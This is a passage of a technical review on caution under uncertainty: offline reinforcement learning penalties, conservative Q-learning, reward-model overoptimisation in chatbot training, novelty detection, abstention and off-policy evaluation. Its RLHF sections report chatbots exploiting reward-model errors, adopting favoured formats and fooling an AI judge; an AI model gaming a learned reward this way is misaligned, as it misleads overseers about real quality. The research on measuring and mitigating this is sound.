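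The method also works without a table if designers can describe each state and action by a list of d features, φ, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The penalty is then β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where β sets how cautious the method is and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over all the records plus the identity matrix. The penalty is large for combinations of features that the records seldom contain. If every state–action pair has its own feature, it reduces to β/√(n + 1) for a pair with n records. When K recorded runs cover the optimal policy well, the loss shrinks as 1/√K. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their bound in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on d and H.

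In practice, the size of the penalty matters a lot. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), a paper on rules for choosing a sequence of medical treatments, warns that the results depend heavily on how tight the margins are. Hoeffding margins ignore how variable the outcomes are, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls them overly pessimistic. If 990 of 1,000 patients survived a treatment, the 95% Hoeffding margin is 0.043, while a margin based on the observed variance is about 0.02.

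The guarantee also assumes that the records come from the same MDP in which the policy will operate. If the records are faulty or the distribution shifts, a well-documented action can have a small penalty even though its estimate is badly wrong.

### How the penalty relates to a worst case

For a single decision, a lower confidence bound is the worst case over an interval. In an MDP, the worst distribution in an L1 ball of radius ε lowers the average value of the next state by at most ε/2 times the gap between the highest and lowest values. A designer who subtracts this amount as a penalty gets nearly the same answer as robust value iteration without searching for the worst distribution. For the sepsis treatment with 40 records, the penalty would be 0.265, and the exact worst case lowered the value by 0.262.

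*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) works out this correspondence for several families of algorithms. One common family is equivalent to a robust MDP in which every action missing from the data earns the lowest possible reward. Such penalties share the main weakness of rectangular sets, because they lower every estimate along a path at once. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) adds that a badly built uncertainty set increases the excess caution, and recommends fitting the set to the policy, much as Russel and Petrik did.

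### Improving on the existing policy

A hospital may care less about the best worst case than about not doing worse than it does now. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, built this aim into the objective. If π_B is the existing policy and 𝒫 the uncertainty set, they solve

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of [ R(π, P) − R(π_B, P) ].

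Keeping the existing policy always gives a difference of zero, so the new policy's worst-case difference can't be negative. If 𝒫 contains the true probabilities, the new policy is at least as good as the existing one.

The more usual test accepts a new policy only if its worst case beats the old policy's best case. Petrik and colleagues give an example where this test is far too strict. A new policy earns 1 more than the old one in a well-understood state. Both then enter a poorly understood state, where they take the same action and get either +10 or −10. The new policy's worst total is −9 and the old policy's best is +10, so the test rejects the change. But both policies would get the same reward in the second state, so the new one is better by 1 in either case.

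As in other robust problems with linked uncertainties, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which no fixed choice of actions guarantees any improvement, but choosing between two actions by coin toss guarantees an improvement of one half.

The problem is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, because the adversary must use the same probabilities to make one policy look bad and the other look good. Petrik and colleagues therefore suggest treating the transitions under the existing policy as known exactly, which is reasonable if that policy produced most of the data. This reduces the problem to an ordinary robust MDP. They tested the approximation on a simulated website whose customers move between levels of satisfaction. With few samples, the plug-in policy could be much worse than the existing one. The approximate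 method changed the existing policy only where the model was good, and it gave the largest gains when data were scarce.

The mail-order company wanted a similar arrangement after its field test. However, the formal guarantee is weaker than a doctor might assume, because it applies to the average over all starting states. A "safe" policy may therefore harm one group of patients if it helps others more.

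### Conservative Q-learning

When the state is a camera image, there are no counts from which to compute a margin. *Conservative Q-learning* pushes down the estimates for unsupported actions during training instead. The network normally learns by minimising the squared gap between Q(s, a) and a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Kumar and colleagues add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

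α × average over recorded states of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ].

The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the term is large when some action has a much higher estimate than the recorded one. Suppose the recorded action has an estimate of 1 and an action that never occurs in the data has an estimate of 5. The term is then about 4, and training lowers the 5 and raises the 1. The squared error soon stops the rise, because the data contain outcomes for the recorded action. With no such outcomes to stop its fall, the other estimate keeps dropping until the action no longer looks attractive.

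If α is large enough and the policy changes slowly, the policy's average value under the learned estimates is a lower bound on its true value. Kumar and colleagues also show what the policy is implicitly maximising in a simplified version with a table. It is the value in the nominal model minus a penalty, which in each state is proportional to

α Σₐ π(s, a) [ π(s, a)/π_β(s, a) − 1 ],

where π_β is the policy that produced the data. If doctors gave a treatment half the time and the new policy always gives it, this comes to α. If they gave it 10% of the time, it is 9α. The expression depends on the treatment's share of the records, so 10 in 100 counts the same as 10,000 in 100,000, and designers should lower α as data accumulate.

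Kumar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and scored it on the same scale, where an expert scores 100. The mixed datasets combine recordings of an expert with recordings of random behaviour. In the mazes, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal by joining parts of recorded routes.

| Dataset | Copying the records | Best earlier offline method | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
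| Running robot, mixed | 1.3 | 30.2 | 92.5 |
| Walking robot, mixed | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Hopping robot, mixed | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Hopping robot, expert only | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Medium maze | 0 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Large maze | 0 | 0 | 15.8 |

The method helps most when the records mix good and bad behaviour, and adds little when an expert produced all of them. The amount of data also matters. On five Atari games, the method beat two rival algorithms on every game with 1% of a large set of recorded play, but lost to one of them on two games with 10%.

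### Optimising a chatbot against a learned reward

The estimated parameter in a chatbot is the reward model, which is fitted to raters' comparisons of replies. Designers usually train the chatbot to maximise the model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. They measure this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also used to define some uncertainty sets. Here it compares the new chatbot's probabilities for each reply with the original's. The penalty resembles pessimism, but it measures distance from the original chatbot, and the replies that raters compared may have come from a different one. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that standard methods still treat the estimated reward as though it were perfect.

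Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n replies and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Finally, they scored the chatbot's replies with the gold model.

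The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 replies, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

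Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger chatbots did not over-optimise more. In these experiments the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings.

The optimizer's curse alone does not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising harder would always raise the gold score on average, though by less than the designers expected from the proxy. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have been of another kind, or that the noise had a different distribution.

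Direct preference methods, which train the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, show the same effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the results of these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Ensembles of reward models

One way to detect unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used labels from a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human ones, and in some tests they reversed a quarter of these labels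 because human raters disagree about that often.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance led to no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which limited the chatbot's performance.

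Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about replies from a chatbot optimised against one of them. Ensembles helped, particularly when their members came from different pretraining runs. For summaries of online posts, best-of-n summaries beat the original model's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% when the choice was made by an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% when the members were pretrained separately.

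But the models in the ensemble also shared errors. Chatbots trained to be helpful began to use a list format in about half of their answers, although it appeared in only 8% of the answers people had rated, whether preferred or rejected. Summaries doubled in length when the chatbots were trained for quality, and became shorter and less numerically detailed when they were trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation can produce replies very different from those in the data, and that the models can all make the same mistakes when they extrapolate to such replies.

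Disagreement among ensemble members can badly understate their error when their errors are correlated. Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average variance among the members' scores is (1 − ρ)σ². If ρ is 0.9, the scores spread only about a third as widely as the true errors, so a penalty based on disagreement is much too small. Adding members doesn't fix this, because the variance of the ensemble's mean error can't fall below ρσ². Later research, including *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), examines when averaging works at all.

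### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Newer theory explains what the ensemble rules assume. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can make a reply's reward lower than the designer believes, but pays a cost for departing from those beliefs. The worst-case reward is then

r̃ = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ],

where the average is over the designer's beliefs about r, and β sets the adversary's cost. A very large β gives the ensemble's mean and a very small one its minimum. If beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty.

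Suppose eight of ten reward models score a reply at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2, and with β = 1 the worst-case reward is −0.46. With β = 0.25 it is −1.60, but the variance formula gives −3.92, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend that formula for small ensembles, because five models are too few to estimate more than a mean and a rough variance. They stress that it works only if the variance reflects the real uncertainty, which it doesn't when the models share errors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) similarly turns a worst case over the reward model's weights into the penalty √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h), up to scaling, where h describes the reply and Σ the range of replies from the original chatbot. Jin and colleagues use the same form of penalty for linear MDPs.

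How far should designers optimise, given the data they have? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing the best of many replies whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain cannot exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

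where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit errors in the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the gain by roughly 40%.

The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. This close fit is somewhat surprising, because the theory assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about other replies, whereas real reward models generalise. The gold model also stands in for people, so the experiment can't show what happens when human raters share a blind spot.

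Other researchers have tried to replace the KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) keeps the chatbot to replies that the reward model's data support. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic. Without a KL penalty, chatbots trained on this model moved far from the original chatbot and still performed well, while those trained on the ordinary reward model exploited its errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where small changes in the chatbot's weights hardly alter the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This method beat a KL penalty in a range of experiments and stopped chatbots from fooling an AI judge on mathematics problems.

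Robust versions of preference training differ in what they let the adversary change. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects only against errors in the probability that people prefer one reply to another. It argues that more data will reduce the uncertainty about prompts and replies, but not the noise in human preferences. *TPO* (2026) also allows for changes in the prompts users send. Its adversary chooses the worst preferences separately for each prompt and set of replies, which makes the uncertainty set rectangular.

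There is less evidence that better uncertainty estimates produce better chatbots. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) was better at identifying which reward predictions to trust on three datasets, but the paper left broader tests of the resulting chatbots to future work. *RewardUQ* (2026), a shared framework for comparing such estimates, leaves out chatbot training so that its effects don't obscure the quality of the estimates.

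### Whether such a system can go beyond past practice

The obvious complaint is that a system that avoids unfamiliar actions will never discover anything. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly documented regions even if their true value is high. If action B succeeds 75% of the time, the policy that picks A gives up 25 percentage points on every decision. Only 27 trials of B with the same average would reverse the choice, but the policy will never try B. Conservative Q-learning can also stay too close to bad data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that its performance fell as the share of random behaviour in the records grew.

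Defenders reply that a system can keep to the data without copying the people who produced them. Jin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require the new policy to resemble the old one. If one doctor handles the first day of sepsis well and another handles the second day well, a pessimistic policy can combine the two and outperform both. The maze results show that this can work. In the medium maze, conservative Q-learning often reached the goal, while copying the recorded behaviour never did. The pessimistic reward model likewise let chatbots move a long way from their initial behaviour.

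This is a good answer when the improvement consists of familiar steps in a new order, but it doesn't help with a treatment that doctors have hardly ever used. Defenders reply, correctly, that no algorithm can learn from data that don't exist. But a designer with good outside knowledge, such as laboratory results for a new drug, may reasonably disagree with the penalty. A trial is the better remedy. Algorithms that learn by trial and error commonly add the margin instead of subtracting it, which would raise B's score to the maximum of 1 and A's to 0.51. They would then try B until its margin had shrunk enough to settle the question, which is more suitable for a website than for an intensive-care ward.

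## The view that the most dangerous errors lie outside the model

A pessimistic policy avoids treatments with few records, but only if those treatments are on its list of actions. Robust methods similarly start from a set of plausible parameters, and Bayesian methods start from a prior over them. Critics argue that all these methods protect only against errors that someone thought to include, and that other errors cause the worst accidents.

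Dietterich's example is a program that identifies insects. Biologists judge the health of a stream by the insects living in it, but sorting them by hand is slow, so Dietterich's group at Oregon State University trained a classifier on images of 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies. It was about 90% accurate on those groups. But a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves, twigs and other species. The classifier assigns every image to one of the 54 groups, so it must label a leaf as an insect.

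The researchers hoped that the program would give such objects low-confidence predictions, which it could then reject. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it wrongly rejected more than 20% of the known insects and wrongly accepted more than 20% of the foreign objects. In a sample of 700 known insects and 300 foreign objects, it would discard more than 140 of the insects and count more than 60 of the foreign objects as known insects.

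A larger uncertainty set would not help. Every distribution in a set around the classifier's output divides all the probability among the 54 groups, so none gives any to "leaf". A prior over the 54 groups also gives "leaf" no probability, and more pictures of stoneflies would not change that.

### Why low confidence is a poor sign of novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better tuning can't fix this. A classifier's confidence reflects how clearly one known label beats the others, not whether any of them fits. A photograph of two familiar objects therefore gets low confidence, while an unfamiliar object gets high confidence if it has the features that separate the known classes.

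Measuring how far an image's learned features lie from those of the training images doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested this measure on images of dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the measure's AUROC was only 0.537. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

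Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, offers the related explanation that networks detect when familiar features are missing but not when new ones are present. A network therefore still classifies an elephant with wings as an elephant, but may flag an ordinary elephant as novel if it is half hidden behind a tree.

Ensembles and Bayesian networks measure uncertainty about the network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as data on the known classes accumulate, but unknown objects don't become rarer. In a test with three classes, Li and colleagues found that this kind of uncertainty became less useful for detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. The same concern applies to any method whose caution depends only on the number of records.

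### Screening inputs before the prediction

Dietterich suggests putting an anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector computes a score A(x) for how unusual the input x is. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system rejects x; otherwise, the classifier makes its prediction.

His group tested this on images of letters. They trained a detector called an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that are quick to separate from the rest as anomalies. The training data contained only the letters A and B, and the detector was then tested on whether it flagged C to Z. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it also had to flag 50% of the As and Bs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common new letters are. If 10 of every 1,000 inputs are new, those settings would produce about 500 alarms, of which 98% would be false.

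Designers can also train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else", but they have to find examples for it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but handled hamsters and mice badly, because they are closer to the known classes.

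### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The designer sets aside n labelled examples not used in training, and scores each by how badly the model fits its true label, such as 1 minus the predicted probability of that label. For coverage of 1 − α, the designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 examples and 90% coverage, this is the 90th score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

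The set then contains the true label with probability at least 90%, no matter how poor the model is. The proof uses only symmetry, meaning that the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking.

That symmetry requires *exchangeability*, which means the set-aside examples and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but distribution shift breaks it. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 92% of common insects and 52% of a rare species that makes up 5% of the images. Overall coverage is the guaranteed 90%. If the rare species makes up half of the next sample, coverage falls to 72%.

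For a leaf, coverage is zero because the true label isn't on the list. An empty prediction set can serve as an alarm, but the guarantee only limits how often familiar inputs trigger it and doesn't ensure that unfamiliar inputs will. In the letter experiment, the anomaly detector worked better than conformal prediction.

### When the incoming data change

Detection is easier if the system can wait for several inputs. *Change-point detection* compares the last k inputs with the k before them and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. Dietterich points out that this delays the alarm by about k steps. Each group needs about 63 inputs to give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in one measurement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A hospital might therefore treat about 63 patients under the new conditions before it detected the change.

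Designers who know that the distribution of inputs has changed often assume *covariate shift*, meaning that the probability of each outcome for a given input has stayed the same. They then weight each old record by p_new(x)/p_old(x), the ratio of the input's new probability to its old one. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients had a high reading on some blood test. Of these, 30% died, compared with 5% of the others, so overall mortality was 10%. At a second hospital, 40% of patients have a high reading. Records with a high reading get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0.75, which gives a predicted mortality of 15% at the second hospital.

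But if the second hospital faces a more dangerous strain that kills 60% of patients with a high reading, actual mortality will be 27%. The designers have blood tests and outcomes from the first hospital, but only blood tests from the second. These data are the same whether the true figure is 15% or 27%, so no test on them can show which is right. A statistical test can detect that the readings have changed, and the weights become very large when the old records contain few patients like the new ones, but neither check reveals a change in the death rate among patients with the same reading.

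Causal models are meant to use relationships that survive such changes. If a hospital sends its worst cases to the most senior doctor, that doctor's patients will die more often. This correlation disappears when the rota changes, but low oxygen still affects the organs in the same way. Dietterich notes that a causal model can predict well in new situations as long as the causal variables are the same. But a new strain changes a causal mechanism, so a model fitted to the old strain can fail too.

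Dietterich also suggests giving a system several ways to recognise a concept, much as SATzilla keeps several methods for one job. A program could recognise a toy arch by its structure, two upright blocks with a third across the top, or by its function, since anyone pushing a toy car through it has to change hands. An unusual arch may fail one test and pass the other. For this to help, the methods have to fail in different ways. Li and colleagues found that detectors combining confidence with feature distance did not consistently beat detectors using either alone, since both measures use the same learned features.

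### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Image recognition has improved greatly since the insect result of 2011. In 2024 Dietterich reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.91 for a simple score, the network's largest raw output. He expects further gains from foundation models, which train on very large datasets and so have features for most things people already know about.

Researchers now usually set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar images it also accepts. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a strong classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each set of unfamiliar images, it reports the best result from 21 detectors.

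| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted by the best detector |
|---|---|
| Plants from a nature website | 1.2% |
| NINCO, checked by hand to exclude known classes | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, also checked by hand | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard, classes similar to the known ones | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, since the best detector varied from row to row and nobody could have picked it in advance. Performance also depends on the classifier. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that on a smaller network, its own method, the best of those it compared, still accepted 70% of the SSB-hard images.

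The last row of the table is a deliberately hard test using 655 ImageNet photographs that experts later found to belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. People had already mislabeled these images, so they are probably harder than most inputs a system will receive.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match pictures to written names. Such a model can reject an image if it fits a name outside the 1,000 classes better than any name inside them. With about 19,600 extra names suggested by a language model, the best system still accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images. With the correct names of the 522 things in the pictures, it accepted 6%. The model could therefore distinguish most of the unfamiliar images, but only when the right names were listed in advance. This strongly supports the critics,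 although the language model's suggestions did cut the average error to 59%, from 75% with names from a dictionary database.

### When a language model should decline to answer

Chatbots have no fixed list of classes, but they face a similar problem with questions that have no good answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks how much of a steroid to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg/kg. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the user hasn't mentioned. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises or missing details.

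Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent that a problem is unsolvable but fail to state this in their answers. The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now well behind the best. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test with questions about concepts that don't exist, still describes the problem as open, and found that a model's behaviour on invented concepts predicts its behaviour on rare real ones well.

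Training can help a great deal. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave small models a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for admitting defeat. A model that maximises this reward should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds c. In practice, ordinary training could collapse into always giving up, because a model that never attempts an answer never gets the reward for succeeding. They instead maximised

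(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)),

which falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to try. On problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, setting c to 0.8 cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and cost only 3.1 percentage points of success. These figures imply that the model declined at least 73% of the problems, and that at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

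Those problems all had answers, so the model only had to estimate whether it could solve them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows that doubt about an answer and doubt about whether a question can be answered are separate signals. A single confidence threshold, much like the rule that failed on the insects, covers only doubt about the answer.

### Cohen and Hutter's agent

Abstaining is most useful when someone else can take over. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that defers to a mentor, and proved that it probably avoids disasters nobody has described to it.

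The agent starts with a prior over a huge collection of world models, which may depend on the whole history rather than on a current state. At each step, it ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their combined probability to exceed β, for example 0.95. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case value over these models. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

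Now take any event E that has never happened, such as a drug reaction unknown to medicine. The collection contains a model that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No observation can count against this model before E occurs, so its posterior probability stays at a fixed ratio, c_E, to that of the true model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

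1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model.

The theorem requires the collection to include the true world and every model within some limit on computing time and memory. A program within that limit must be able to tell whether E has happened. Rewards in the real world must always exceed some positive minimum. β must also be very close to 1. If w is 0.1 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.999999. Designers can't calculate c_E for an event they haven't thought of, so they can't know whether their β is high enough. The mentor can also cause E, so the designers must trust the mentor not to.

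The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the chance that it defers falls to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth one half, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. But the theory includes no estimate of how long this takes, and with a realistic collection of models, nobody could compute the agent's choices. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as a template for practical approximations.

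Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that earlier performance guarantees of this type compare the agent with the mentor only from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that has already ruined everything can then count as doing well. Their algorithm asks for help when a state is far from any it has seen, and assumes that what it learned in one state mostly holds in similar ones. They prove that its average loss per step, compared with a mentor who starts from the same initial state, shrinks to zero, and so does its rate of asking. The guarantee is weak when states have many dimensions. With n dimensions, halving the bound on the average loss takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times for one dimension and about 4 million for ten.

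If one unfamiliar action leads to permanent success and another to permanent ruin, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied agents that can abstain safely but have no mentor. These agents can still learn if the inputs come from one fixed distribution, but not if every input is far from anything familiar.

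### Which shifts an uncertainty set covers

Cohen and Hutter object that robust MDPs assume that transition probabilities are roughly known everywhere, which would require someone to have observed every failure the policy is meant to avoid. This is only partly fair, because when an action has no records, an uncertainty set built from counts contains every distribution over the listed states, so a robust policy will usually prefer a better-known alternative.

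Supporters of robust methods can also reply that the guarantee doesn't depend on why the probabilities changed. When a robust policy is computed with a rectangular set, its guarantee holds from each state separately, so it covers any change in the mix of patients among the listed states. It also covers any change in the transition probabilities that stays inside the set, even if they change at every step. If a contaminated batch of a drug makes deaths more common by less than the set allows, the guarantee still holds, even though nobody thought of contamination.

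The set must be large enough to cover the shift, however. In the sepsis example, the L1 radius was 0.53 for treatment A but 0.17 for treatment B, which had ten times as many records. Suppose a new strain moves 20 percentage points of probability from the other outcomes to death, an L1 distance of 0.40. The guarantee would still hold for A but not for B. Designers who want protection against shift therefore need a margin that doesn't shrink as records accumulate.

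No such margin covers an outcome that has no state in the model, or a harm that the reward leaves out. Designers can add a state called "anything else", with a value of zero, and let the adversary send the process there with probability up to 1% at each step. If rewards are never negative and don't depend on the next state, this turns the robust Bellman equation into the ordinary one with γ replaced by 0.99γ. The policy then gives slightly less weight to future rewards, but the change doesn't penalize unfamiliar actions more than familiar ones. To penalize them more, designers would have to raise the 1% limit for the actions most likely to go wrong in unlisted ways, and they would need something outside the MDP, such as an anomaly detector, to identify those actions.

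## Whether tests on historical data reveal the error before deployment

Robust sets, penalties and anomaly detectors are worth using only if ordinary testing would miss the errors they guard against. If tests on held-out records show which policies depend on misleading estimates, designers can discard those policies before deployment. Otherwise, designers have to build the protection into how the system makes decisions.

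Supporters of plain estimates expect fresh data to expose an inflated value, as it did for the mail-order company's promised profits. Robust and Bayesian methods give ranges that should contain the true value about as often as their designers claim. Researchers who keep to the data expect tests to work only for policies close to past practice. Critics who worry about errors outside the model expect some policies to pass every test and still fail in use, because the test records have the same faults as the training records.

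### Estimating the value of a policy that nobody has followed

Designers can test a prediction by comparing it with what happened, but a treatment policy is harder to test because the records show only the results of the treatments doctors chose. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of a new policy from data gathered under a different one.

Many methods use *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients who happened to receive the treatments that the new policy would have chosen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula. For N patients with total rewards Rₙ, the estimated value is

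V̂ = (1/N) Σₙ wₙ Rₙ, where wₙ = Πₜ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π_b is the probability that doctors chose action aₜ in state sₜ, π_e is the probability under the new policy, and the product covers every decision in the patient's stay. If doctors give the recommended dose half the time, a patient who receives it at two steps in a row gets a weight of four, to represent that patient and three similar patients who didn't receive it both times.

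When the new policy always picks one action per state, a patient's weight becomes zero if a doctor chooses differently even once. The number of patients with nonzero weight therefore falls exponentially with the length of the stay. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data. If all their stays were the same length, the expected numbers of patients with nonzero weight would be as follows.

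| Chance at each step that doctors give the recommended dose | Patients who count after 10 steps | Patients who count after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,344 | 469 |
| 80% | 414 | 44 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.004 |

On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients counted in the evaluation of the sepsis policy that Gottesman and colleagues learned. Even if those 25 were typical patients with equal weights, an observed mortality of 20% would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. But their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients counted.

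The basic formula gave estimates that were wrong by many orders of magnitude, although the true value had to lie between −100 and 100. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which keeps the estimate within the range of recorded outcomes but introduces some bias.

*Model-based* evaluation avoids the shortage of matching patients by computing the policy's value in an estimated MDP. The estimate is much less noisy, but it is affected by every error in the model. Gottesman and colleagues used a reward of 100 for survival, −100 for death and a discount factor of 0.95. With no deaths, stays of 13 blocks would give a value of about 51. Using their model, they estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require no deaths and stays of only about seven blocks.

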